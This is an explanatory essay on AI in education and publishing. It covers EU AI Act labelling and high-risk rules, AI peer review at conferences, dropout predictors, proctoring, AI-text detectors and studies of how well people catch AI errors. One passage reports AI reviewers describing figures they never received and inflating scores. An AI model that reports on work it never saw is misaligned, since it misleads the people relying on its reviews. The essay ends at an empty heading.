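Textbooks and study guides may come under a different part of the AI Act. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

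The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's page on the rules, so publishers cannot wait until the high-risk duties start in December 2027. Text published before that date in August needs no label, but a chapter that AI wrote in June and that came out in September does, unless the exception applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

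Under the European Commission's guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text, as in academic peer review. The review must include at least a fact check. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the substance, and uses that authority in practice. The Commission doesn't accept spell-checking, automated review, the mere existence of an editorial policy, or approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content as human review or editorial control.

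These criteria reflect the difference between editing a text and signing it off. They are not met when one AI system writes an article, another reviews and edits it, and a person corrects the grammar. The Commission gives almost the same case as an example of text that still needs a label.

A publisher can lose the exception even after an adequate review, because the Commission treats text as AI-generated if AI makes substantive changes after the editor approves it. If an editor approves a chapter on elections and the publisher then has AI shorten it for younger readers, someone has to review the shorter version, because leaving out one qualification can make a correct statement false. Similarly, the Commission accepts an AI-supported translation of a human-written article if a person reviews the translation.

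### Proving that someone reviewed it

The Commission also published a code of practice on 10 June. As *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) makes clear, the code is voluntary. Signatories that rely on the exception need a policy with at least two elements, under the text that the European Commission (2026) issued:

- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
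- an overview of the organisational measures and staff that ensure proper review before publication

Signatories must also publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility. These can be for a post or a company rather than a named editor. In a book, they can go on the page that lists the publisher and edition. Broadcasters and press publishers that already follow media standards can rely on their existing procedures. A textbook company probably can't, because EU media law concerns programmes and press publications.

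The code doesn't require a record of each review, which spares small publishers a lot of paperwork. But the exception depends on whether someone examined the particular text, and a policy shows only that the publisher has editors and a procedure. A publisher with only a policy couldn't show a regulator who had checked, for example, a chapter on vaccines. A short note of who read the chapter, what they checked and what they changed, which the code allows, would help provide that evidence and make it harder for approval to become routine.

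Publishers that don't sign the code can prove compliance in other ways. The Commission expects them to compare their own measures with the code's, and warns that regulators may ask them for more information.

### Are textbooks and study guides covered?

None of the examples in the Commission's guidelines is a textbook, so whether textbooks are covered depends on the three parts of the definition. A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, free or for payment. A textbook on general sale meets that test. A worksheet a teacher gives her own class probably doesn't, since the Commission excludes texts for closed groups and for use inside an organisation. An online course that hundreds of schools subscribe to is harder to classify. Each pupil needs a login, but the Commission counts subscription content as published, and the readers have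 little in common.

The text must also aim to inform the public. Textbooks seem to meet this condition, although a publisher could argue that they exist to teach pupils instead. The Commission asks only whether a text is intended to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, as textbooks are. Its list of texts outside the rule includes fantasy novels and most advertising but no educational material.

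Whether a textbook is covered will depend on whether it deals with matters of public interest. The Commission includes politics, public health, the environment and scientific developments that may be the subject of public debate. A book on climate change or government therefore seems to be covered, but a guide to solving quadratic equations probably isn't, because that subject is rarely debated in public. A statistics textbook could contain both kinds of material, explaining averages in one chapter and using real vaccine trials in the next. The code allows a publisher to label only the part that AI wrote.

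| Text | Is a label needed? |
|---|---|
| Self-published AI book on climate change that nobody reviewed | Yes, by the Commission's own example |
| Climate textbook that a specialist reviewed for a named publisher | No, the exception applies |
| Unreviewed AI guide to quadratic equations | Probably not, for lack of public interest |
| Study guide that a chatbot writes for one student | Probably not, because nobody has published it |
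| Reviewed chapter on elections that AI then rewrites | Yes, unless someone reviews the new version |

Established textbook publishers will seldom need the label if their editors keep reviewing text as they always have. The rule matters more for cheap study guides, self-published books and marketplaces where teachers sell materials to each other. A teacher who sells an AI-written booklet on elections can probably use the exception too. She may know the subject well enough to review the text herself, and the guidelines do not appear to prohibit one person from being both the reviewer and the person responsible. But she has to do the review, and buyers have little chance of finding out whether she did.

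According to the code's preamble, disclosure concerns a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness, so neither the label nor its absence indicates quality. A labelled text may be accurate, and a text written almost entirely by AI may carry no label if an editor reviewed it, in which case readers will usually never know that AI wrote it.

### AI reviewers at journals and conferences

Peer reviewers advise a journal editor, who decides whether to accept a paper. The main guidance keeps both roles with people, though much of it concerns confidentiality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, said in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. By the same reasoning, an AI tool could not be the editor responsible for a rejection. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) warned in its January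 2024 recommendations that putting a manuscript into an AI system may breach confidentiality.

In 2023, Elsevier told editors not to use generative AI to help evaluate or decide on manuscripts, although the company used its own AI tools to check for missing sections and plagiarism. Springer Nature asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools. Publishers revise these policies often, so editors should check the current wording.

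Computer science conferences, where researchers in that field publish much of their work, have been more willing to experiment. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. Its organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to test calculations, searched for related work and then criticised its own draft. It finished all the reviews in under a day, at less than $1 per paper.

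The organisers left the decisions to people. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Senior committee members read them alongside the human reviews when deciding which papers should go forward. The team inspected the output for the first 30% of papers before running the rest, and a person investigated problems that an automated check flagged. In the terms used for marking, this was oversight of the system rather than human review of every output, which seems reasonable because the AI reviews did not count as votes.

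Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members, and received 5,834 responses. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points, was in identifying technical errors. The AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria. They were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors and offer unhelpful suggestions.

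| Statement about the AI reviews | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were useful | Everyone | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| They found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching | Reviewers and senior members | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| They overlooked points a person would probably have caught | Reviewers and senior members | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| They changed my evaluation of the paper | Reviewers and senior members | 13.8% | 55.6% |
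| They raised important points that human reviews had omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

The second and third rows give good reason to use both kinds of reviewer, but they don't show that the conference made better decisions. The survey was voluntary, respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and many authors had an interest in the outcome. A survey also can't count errors that everyone missed. The team tested its system on published papers with deliberately inserted flaws, and it found far more of the flaws than a simple AI reviewer did, but that test only compared one AI system with another.

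*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) is less favourable. It reports tests on papers with verified errors, in which AI reviewers failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. When given the figures, they gave slightly higher scores and were worse at finding errors. AAAI's more favourable results may be partly due to its more elaborate system. Authors and reviewers may also be impressed by a long, confident list of technical criticisms, even if it misses the most important error.

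A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from the quality of the papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes one at ICML, another large AI conference, which assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on using language models and 912 to a permissive one. Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, the researchers could compare the scores, confidence, length and quality of reviews of the same paper. The trial measures the effect of the policy rather than of AI use, because reviewers may choose not to use AI when allowed or may break a restriction. Biswas and colleagues note that some reviewers already use AI against explicit guidance.

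### A filter that rejects before an editor reads

At AAAI, people read the AI reviews before they rejected any papers. Suppose instead that a journal with 10,000 submissions a year has an AI system reject the 3,000 it ranks lowest, and editors see only the rest. The journal can still name a person who holds editorial responsibility, but that person's only control over those 3,000 papers was choosing the system and its threshold.

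The case for such a filter is strongest where it applies fixed rules. If a submission has no ethics statement or is twice the permitted length, a program can return it and the author can fix the problem. This takes little judgement, like marking a blank exam answer. The case is weaker when the filter judges whether a paper is original or its evidence convincing, because journals appoint editors to make those judgements.

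Editors would also find it very hard to notice the filter's mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 papers deserve publication and the filter wrongly rejects 5% of those, or 50 papers. Editors then read 7,000 papers, of which 950 deserve publication. The filter looks like a success because that share has risen from 10% to almost 14%, and editors can't learn about the 50 wrongly rejected papers from the ones they read.

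The journal could roughly estimate the filter's error rate by sending a random 300 of the 3,000 rejected papers to ordinary reviewers without mentioning the filter. It would expect to find about five good papers and could reverse those rejections, but the other 45 good papers would stay rejected. Spot checks in marking have the same weakness.

The filter would be safer if it only proposed rejections and an editor confirmed each one after looking at the paper. At five minutes each, 3,000 papers would take 250 hours a year. A large publisher can staff that, but a journal run by volunteers may not be able to. If it can't, it could more easily defend a filter limited to formal requirements than one that makes scholarly judgements nobody checks.

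In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), AI reviews of accepted and rejected submissions to the ICLR conference received similar quality ratings, with average differences of at most 0.37 points on five- or seven-point scales. This suggests that AI reviews are not noticeably worse for papers that reviewers would reject. But a language model gave the ratings, and a well-written review can still recommend the wrong decision.

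Rejected authors have little recourse under European law. Article 50(4) concerns published text, so it does not apply to a rejection. An author could try to argue that the rejection was a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but she would have to show that one journal's rejection affected her as seriously as being refused a loan. That would be difficult when she can submit the paper elsewhere.

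An author whose paper is rejected by an AI filter can ask the journal why, but an editor who has never read the paper can only pass on the filter's reasons. Those reasons may be wrong, since AI reviewers have described figures that they never received. An editor who opened the paper would quickly notice such a mistake, but with this kind of filter nobody opens it unless the author complains.

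## Tracking progress and monitoring conduct

A tracking system can keep a tutor from noticing a struggling student, much as a journal's filter can keep editors from seeing a good paper. But much of what tracking systems produce has smaller consequences. Suppose a school uses a maths platform that records every exercise its 13-year-olds attempt. The platform can show a pupil that she keeps misreading negative signs, or show her teacher that half the class does. It can also alert the head of year that she may fail, or recommend placing her in the lower maths set in September.

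| Use of the data | Who acts on it | What a mistake can do | Oversight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback to the learner | The learner | Waste some practice | Sample checks and a way to report errors |
| Information for the teacher | The teacher | Misdirect a lesson | A teacher who knows the class |
| Risk flag | A tutor or adviser | Stigmatise a learner, or leave one without help | Someone looks into each flag and looks for missed learners |
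| Placement | The school | Change what the learner can study next | A person decides each case before it takes effect |

The need for oversight increases further down the table because mistakes become harder to undo. The pupil can ignore bad feedback, and her teacher will soon notice if a lesson on negative signs was unnecessary. But if the school wrongly puts her in the lower set, she may never meet the topics she would need to move back up. By the following summer she will have fallen behind, and the original recommendation will look correct.

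### Tutoring and placement

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adaptive tutors and learning analytics platforms fall outside point 3(b) of Annex III as long as their output doesn't feed into grades. Under the same draft, point 3(c) covers AI that assesses what level of education a person will receive or can access, including whether they can move up within a school or qualify for a new programme.

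The European Commission considers a tool high-risk if it recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes for new students. The same applies to a tool that recommends placements for children with special educational needs, using data such as IQ tests, teachers' comments on behaviour, psychologists' reports and medical history. The Commission accepts that staff make the final decision and may override these recommendations, but it still classes the tools as high-risk because they could misclassify students and harm their long-term prospects.

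A recommendation can fall outside point 3(c) if it is meant for the student. The Commission's example is a system that suggests next year's courses based on the interests and career goals a student has entered, where the institution doesn't use the suggestions. Research on general trends in education is also outside, because it involves no decisions about individuals.

The boundary with adaptive tutoring is less clear. The Commission excludes systems that adjust the difficulty of course materials, but its description of point 3(c) includes choosing the most suitable "training module" for a student's next step. A module can be a single week's work, and adaptive tutors routinely choose those. The two passages are easiest to reconcile if point 3(c) applies when the choice decides which course or level a student is in, but not when it rearranges the work within a course.

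Support for dyslexia is similarly hard to classify. The Commission says point 3(b) does not cover a learning companion that changes fonts, reads text aloud and adjusts the pace, but under point 3(c) it mentions a system that recommends extra reading and writing support for a student with dyslexia. The companion adapts material the student already has, whereas the other system may help decide what support the school gives her. A product that did both would need to be classified by the second function.

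Paragraph 215 of the draft, which covers profiling, concerns systems that already fall within one of the four uses in point 3. The Commission writes there that education systems often profile learners and "should always be classified as high-risk", even if they meet a condition for exemption. Paragraph 224 leaves analytics platforms that track each student's progress out of the high-risk category, although such tracking is hard to do without profiling. The two paragraphs are consistent because a platform outside the four uses does not need an exemption, even if it profiles students.

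A dashboard can therefore become high-risk as soon as it takes on a new purpose. If the maths platform only shows error patterns that help the teacher plan lessons, it is outside the high-risk class. If the provider adds a predicted grade for teachers to use in end-of-year reports, the platform falls within point 3(b). Adding a recommended set for September would bring it within point 3(c). Because the platform profiles each pupil, the provider can't then claim that the platform plays only a preparatory part in either decision, and all the high-risk duties apply. If a school decides on its own initiative to use the original dashboard to choose sets, it may take on those duties itself.

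The Commission's education examples do not include a system that predicts which students will drop out. A system whose risk flags lead only to a phone call and an offer of tutoring resembles learning analytics and is probably outside point 3. But if a college uses the same flags to decide whether a student may continue to the second year, the system helps determine what education that student can access. The provider would have to consider which of these uses its own documents describe.

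### Wisconsin's dropout predictor

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year it estimated the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8, aged roughly 10 to 14, would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about the pupil and the school, including test scores, family income and race. School counsellors mainly used the results to decide which incoming ninth graders to look at first.

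The DPI set a cut-off at an estimated 78.5% chance of graduating, with a margin of about three points on either side. It labelled pupils below the margin high risk, those within it moderate risk and those above it low risk. The department chose the cut-off to balance the numbers in each category, so a pupil's label depended partly on how many pupils schools could be asked to consider.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with what happened to them. The table converts the paper's percentages into approximate numbers per 1,000 pupils.

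| Label | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

The labels sorted pupils well, since those at high risk were about ten times as likely as those at low risk not to graduate on time. But about 70% of the pupils labelled high-risk did graduate on time, some perhaps because they received help, so a counsellor who treated the label as a forecast would have been wrong about most of them. If she had looked only at high-risk pupils, she would also have missed the roughly half of those not graduating on time who had a moderate or low label.

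The system also made different errors for White and non-White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, it gave White pupils a score of around 35% and non-White pupils a score closer to 60%. A school starting with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups were equally at risk.

In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students had a different complaint, that White students were labelled high-risk much less often. Both complaints can be justified, because graduation rates in Wisconsin differed widely by race. In 2019–20, over 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that when groups succeed at different rates, no method can satisfy all the usual definitions of fairness at once.

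Suppose, for example, that in each group a flag catches half of the students who won't graduate, and 30% of the students it flags don't graduate. Among 1,000 White students, 60 will not graduate. The flag catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 70 others, or 7% of the White students who will graduate. Among 1,000 Black students, 250 will not graduate. The flag catches 125 of them and wrongly flags about 290 others, or 39% of the Black students who will graduate. The flag is equally reliable for both groups by the first two measures, but among students who will graduate, Black students are over five times as likely as White students to be flagged.

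Someone therefore has to decide whether it is worse to miss a student or to flag one unnecessarily. That depends on what the school does after a flag, which the company that builds the model may not know. Missing a student is probably worse if a flag brings tutoring that students want, but unnecessary flags are worse if a flag mainly gives a student a bad reputation.

Perdomo and colleagues estimated whether the labels helped by comparing pupils with scores just above and just below the boundary between two labels. These pupils were almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation at the boundary would suggest that the label had an effect. Labelling pupils high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of nearly 12, so the data are compatible with either a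 useful gain or no gain.

Earlier American trials were no more encouraging. In 2014, the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, the assigned schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on the other outcomes, including low grades and suspensions. Many of these schools struggled to put the system into practice.

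The weak result in Wisconsin may be poor evidence about the predictions themselves. The DPI told schools which pupils to consider first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores. There was also no systematic record of what schools did for the pupils. If one counsellor arranged weekly tutoring and another did nothing, both pupils would have the same label in the data.

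Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores. Predictions based only on information about schools and districts were slightly less accurate, but they worked just as well for choosing which pupils to help, partly because Wisconsin is so segregated by income and race. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The state could have given those schools more money without labelling individual children, though this would do less for a struggling pupil in a successful school. The researchers warn against assuming that the result would hold in very different places, such as New York City.

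In October 2023, Wisconsin DPI told district administrators that it was pausing the system and removing its data from their dashboards, to explore tools that better met the needs of staff and students.

### What advisers add

More recent studies examine more closely what people do after a prediction. Georgia State University took part in a randomised trial of support that combined an early-warning system with regular reviews of students' degree plans and prompt help from advisers. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after four years, the university's 520 supported students had earned more credits and slightly higher grades than the 517 who received ordinary advice. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher.

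These gains required a lot of human work. The specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings, or about ten for each supported student. Three advisers worked at any one time, each with roughly 170 students. The trial can't show how much the alerts contributed, because the supported students received the whole package. Only Georgia State had significant positive results among the eleven institutions that took part, so the same software would not necessarily help students at another university.

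Schechtman and colleagues looked for signs that the advisers used information the algorithm lacked. Among students with similar administrative data, they tested whether the help an adviser chose was related to how the student later did. Such a link could mean that the adviser knew something relevant that was missing from the records. By this test, advisers plausibly used extra knowledge to target about two in three interventions. The test can't prove that the advisers' judgement caused the improvement, but their notes do mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances.

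Every day, a system at Massey University in New Zealand calculates each student's chance of completing a qualification. The support team uses the score as one of its main inputs when deciding whom to contact. Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani (2025), in *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, matched 1,859 students who received support with similar students who did not. The supported students failed fewer courses and earned higher grades, but the evidence that they finished their qualifications faster was weak.

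This was not a randomised trial, and one of the researchers works in the university's student services. Matching can account for earlier grades and risk scores, but not for unrecorded factors such as a student's motivation or a sick parent. Susnjak and colleagues cite a randomised trial elsewhere with a similar result, in which students with a 31–40% predicted chance of finishing were more likely to stay enrolled if they received motivational contact. Together, these studies suggest that contact can help, but they are weaker evidence on whether it matters that a machine chose whom to contact.

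The Ontario study by McConvey and colleagues concerns the students whom such systems miss. It describes a composite case of an international student who is struggling in his third language. Because most international students before him completed their courses, the model predicts a good chance of success for him. He never appears on the adviser's list, so she first learns about him when he fails to register for the next term.

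A college that buys its system usually can't change the model, but it can adjust the scores afterwards. McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of adjusting scores to make them fairer, using 168,550 student records and simulating the limits that a supplier's contract would impose. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the differences between groups. Two of the methods favoured groups that were already doing well, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. A college's fairness figures could therefore improve while its advisers continued to miss the same kinds of students.

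### Turning a flag into help

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a prediction improves a student's grades only if someone acts on it, for example by providing tutoring or money. The person who receives a flag therefore needs to decide whether it is correct and also find out what is wrong, which is rarely clear from the score. Of two students with the same 40% chance of finishing, one may need a laptop and the other a different course.

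An accurate flag may still come too late to be useful, such as one raised in week ten, after the deadline to switch courses. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) notes that early-warning systems typically identify who is at risk but not when that risk peaks. It proposes updating the estimates weekly from students' online activity and checking whether a rule for triggering help would widen gaps by gender or disability. So far the method only simulates support, so it doesn't show whether the support works.

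A flag becomes a label when it outlasts the problem or is seen by people who don't need to see it. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former Wisconsin student, said that listing children as high-risk meant "you're already labeling them". She credited her success to people who gave her a second chance. A few interviews can't show how often labels discourage students, and the Wisconsin estimates don't rule out either harm or benefit.

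As a precaution, a tutor can open with "How is the course going?" without mentioning the score. She can offer help that the student is free to refuse, note what she did, and close the flag when the reason for it has passed. If the student is managing well, the flag should not carry over into the next year or be shown to the teacher who marks the student's essays. Schechtman and colleagues mention the further danger that predictions may lead advisers to steer minority students towards easier subjects. An adviser who does this has turned an offer of support into a placement decision.

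Someone also has to check on students the system hasn't flagged. A tutor could ask teachers each month which students they are worried about, or phone a small random sample of students with good scores. Neither method needs another algorithm, and both would give the Ontario student a chance of being noticed before the winter term.

### Exams, emotions and AI-written essays

Monitoring for misconduct differs from tracking progress because it is used to accuse learners rather than help them. Under point 3(d), AI is high-risk if it monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour during tests. This applies to exams in a hall or online, whether the system analyses the data live or later. The European Commission gives examples of systems that use facial recognition, keystroke analysis and screen monitoring to look for things like forbidden materials or a second person in the room.

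The Commission limits the point to supervised tests that count towards a grade or evaluation. A tool that checks homework for plagiarism falls outside it, because the student has already finished the work without supervision. AI-text detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote an essay, seem to fall outside it for the same reason when a university runs them on coursework. This legal difference doesn't reflect the stakes for students, who can lose a degree over a coursework essay as easily as over an exam.

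Some monitoring is illegal in the EU even if a teacher reviews every inference the AI makes. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An exam system may record that a candidate left her seat, but it may not infer from her face that she is afraid and treat that as a sign of cheating. According to the European Parliament, the Act's prohibitions took effect in February 2025, almost three years before the high-risk duties begin.

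England's rules on remote exams are somewhat less strict than its ban on AI as a sole marker. In December 2023, Ofqual told awarding organisations that using AI alone to supervise candidates in remote exams is "unlikely to be compliant" with its regulations. Ofqual considers human involvement currently the best way to prevent cheating and ensure that work is authentic, but it will review this as evidence develops. An awarding organisation might therefore persuade Ofqual to accept a well-tested system, though launching one without asking would be risky.

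Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises awarding organisations dealing with suspected AI use in coursework to treat detection tool output as evidence, but not as the sole basis for a decision. It also advises them to consider how often a tool wrongly flags honest work or misses cheating. The advice explains how Ofqual's existing malpractice rules apply and creates no new requirements.

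The arithmetic supports this caution even for a fairly good detector. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 40 of them but also flags 2% of the 950 that students wrote themselves. It flags 59 essays, 19 of them wrongly. Talking to all 59 students would put those 19 through an unpleasant meeting, but failing all 59 on the score alone would fail the 19 for their own work, while ten who used AI would pass.

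A tutor needs evidence that doesn't come from the detector to separate the two groups. She could look at earlier drafts, compare the essay with work the student wrote under supervision, or ask the student to explain an argument in it. Running the essay through another detector adds little if both tools react to the same style of writing. Ofqual also warns that moderators who concentrate too much on AI misuse may have less attention for the rest of their work, and suggests preventing misuse through supervision and changes to the task.

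### Confirming a proctor's suspicion

One of the Commission's examples under point 3(d) is hard to reconcile with the rest of its draft. A proctor supervising an online test sees a student repeatedly look away from the screen, suspects cheating, and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system, trained on known cases of cheating, reports that the student's behaviour is consistent with cheating and highlights unusual typing or mouse movements. The proctor reviews the report and decides whether to investigate. The Commission considers the system exempt because it improves the result of a completed human activity.

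The exemption requires the human activity to be complete and to have produced a result. A suspicion only starts an inquiry, and the proctor consults the system because she has not reached a conclusion. The argument for the exemption still has some merit, since the proctor noticed the behaviour first, the system imposes no penalty, and the Commission elsewhere allows a system under this exemption to "verify or refine" human work.

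The report also adds its own assessment. A proctor who saw a student look away now also reads that the student's typing resembles that of known cheats, which may well decide whether the student faces a formal investigation. The Commission says that an improvement should not change a person's rights or legal position, and that all the exemptions should be read in light of the rule against material influence. The Commission keeps placement tools in the high-risk class under point 3(c) even though staff can override them, and there seems to be little reason to give more weight to a proctor's freedom to disregard a report.

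Profiling is a more serious obstacle to the exemption, because the rule on profiling is in the Act itself. The system automatically processes personal data and compares a student's behaviour with patterns of dishonesty. The legal definition of profiling includes analysing behaviour and reliability. A provider could argue that the system evaluates only a few minutes of typing and not the student as a person, but the report is useful to the proctor only because it suggests that this student may be cheating. If this is profiling, the exemption is unavailable even if the proctor's work was complete.

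A provider might instead argue that point 3(d) does not cover the system, because it applies only to AI that both monitors and detects, and here a person did the monitoring. Whether this argument holds depends on where the keystroke data came from. If the product recorded every candidate's typing in case a proctor later had a question, it was monitoring all of them.

The example may be dropped from the final guidelines, and providers would be unwise to base a product on it. They would have a better claim to an exemption for a tool that finds and plays the two minutes of video around the time in the proctor's notes, so that she can see whether the student was reading from a hidden page or looking at a crying child in the doorway.

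## What makes human review effective

A proctor with the right two minutes of video can still misjudge it, or accept the system's flag without watching it. The law can require someone to be present with the power to intervene, but whether that person catches mistakes depends on how people behave once they have a machine's answer. Researchers have only recently begun to test this with teachers.

### The five abilities in Article 14

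Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what oversight of a high-risk system has to make possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
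- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

A lecturer using an essay-marking tool might need to know that it marks strong essays too low and whether a mark of 62 is firm or a rough estimate. She would also need to be able to change the 62 to 70, and to stop the whole batch if the tool is using last year's mark scheme.

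The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, so it doesn't entitle exam candidates to a second marker.

Systems must be capable of being "effectively overseen", but the article doesn't define effectiveness or say what share of errors an overseer should catch. A lecturer could have all five abilities and still approve every mark unread. The argument that review protects learners therefore needs several further steps:

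1. Some of the AI's marks are wrong.
2. A reviewer can tell which ones.
3. She has the time and authority to change them.
4. She does change them.
5. Review therefore prevents harm.

Human review corrects a wrong mark only if the reviewer both recognises the error and changes the mark. If a reviewer recognises half of the wrong marks and changes half of those, three quarters of the errors still reach learners.

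### Which marks are wrong

The Texas and Washington results make the first step easy to accept. In newer studies, the errors also often lean in one direction. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared an AI agent with a human grader on 20 handwritten university exam papers. Even with three rubric files, the agent gave 0.68 marks more on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 1.01). That makes little difference to most students but could decide the grade of someone at a boundary.

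The University of Cambridge describes a report in which AI systems pulled essay marks towards the middle. On average, every system gave several points less than human markers to an essay they had marked at 75 out of 100, and several points more to one they had marked at 50. A lecturer who knows this can check the best and weakest essays most carefully. The report uses human marks as the standard, so some of the difference may come from the human markers.

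Individual errors are harder for a reviewer to find. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and recorded how far they agreed with each. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away from the original. They analysed 26 of these planted errors.

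The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Rating videos differs from marking essays, but both involve judging work against a rubric. The conditions were fairly favourable, because the instructions warned the experts that the AI could be wrong and the researchers kept only errors that someone could verify from the video.

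A reviewer's subject knowledge limits which errors they can find. One video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of the cell cycle. The AI identified the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A geography teacher who reviews AI marks in biology is likely to miss errors for the same reason.

### Time and authority

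In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) calculates the marking load for a class of 50 students who each write a 1,500-word essay. A lecturer who reads each essay once and writes 200 words of feedback on it reads and writes 85,000 words in total. At 250 words a minute, the reading alone takes five hours. If she spends two minutes reviewing each AI-marked essay, she finishes in less than two hours but can read only a third of each one. She would notice an essay on the wrong topic, but not an argument that contradicts itself near the end.

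There is little experimental evidence on how much time pressure affects teachers who review AI marks. It could make them rely on the AI more, though Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, also allow that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue may prompt stronger independent judgement. Greater reliance seems more likely when a lecturer still has 40 essays to mark late at night.

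Participants in these studies could enter any score they chose without having to persuade a head of department or fill in a form, so a lack of authority does not explain the errors they left in place. That authority is easier to grant in an experiment than in a school.

### Scores that teachers could see were wrong

Goulas and colleagues gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the proposed score was too harsh and a fair score was 8, while others saw only one, so the proposed score was too lenient and a fair score was 2. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the score. Each teacher then entered their own grade.

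| Proposed score | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's score | Average distance from the fair grade, AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 when the work deserved 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 when the work deserved 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers started with a score that was three points off. When the score was too harsh and attributed to AI, they removed only about half of the error on average, although the list gave them everything they needed to remove all of it. For harsh scores, the AI label increased the remaining error by 22%, or 0.3 points, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as subject and county. Without this adjustment, the difference was 0.2 points, or about 14%. For lenient scores, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the remaining errors were larger than for harsh scores, regardless of who had supposedly given the score.

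Goulas and colleagues conclude that the proposed score strongly anchored teachers' judgement, pulling their own grades towards it. This is plausible, but every teacher saw a proposed score of 5, so the experiment has no group that graded the exercise unaided. Some teachers may instead have wanted to give credit for effort. A trial planned in *Teacher Biases and AI* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) would include an unaided group. Of its 3,000 teachers, a third would mark without AI, and 500 would use an assistant that gives deliberately harsh guidance. The registration gives no results.

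The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. A school might well choose teachers like these to supervise its AI tools. But the differences between groups are uncertain, and the researchers advise caution about them.

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The teachers' answers only partly support this. They rated the AI as less able than a human colleague whether its score was harsh or lenient, though the difference was smaller when the score was harsh.

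### When a reviewer makes a good mark worse

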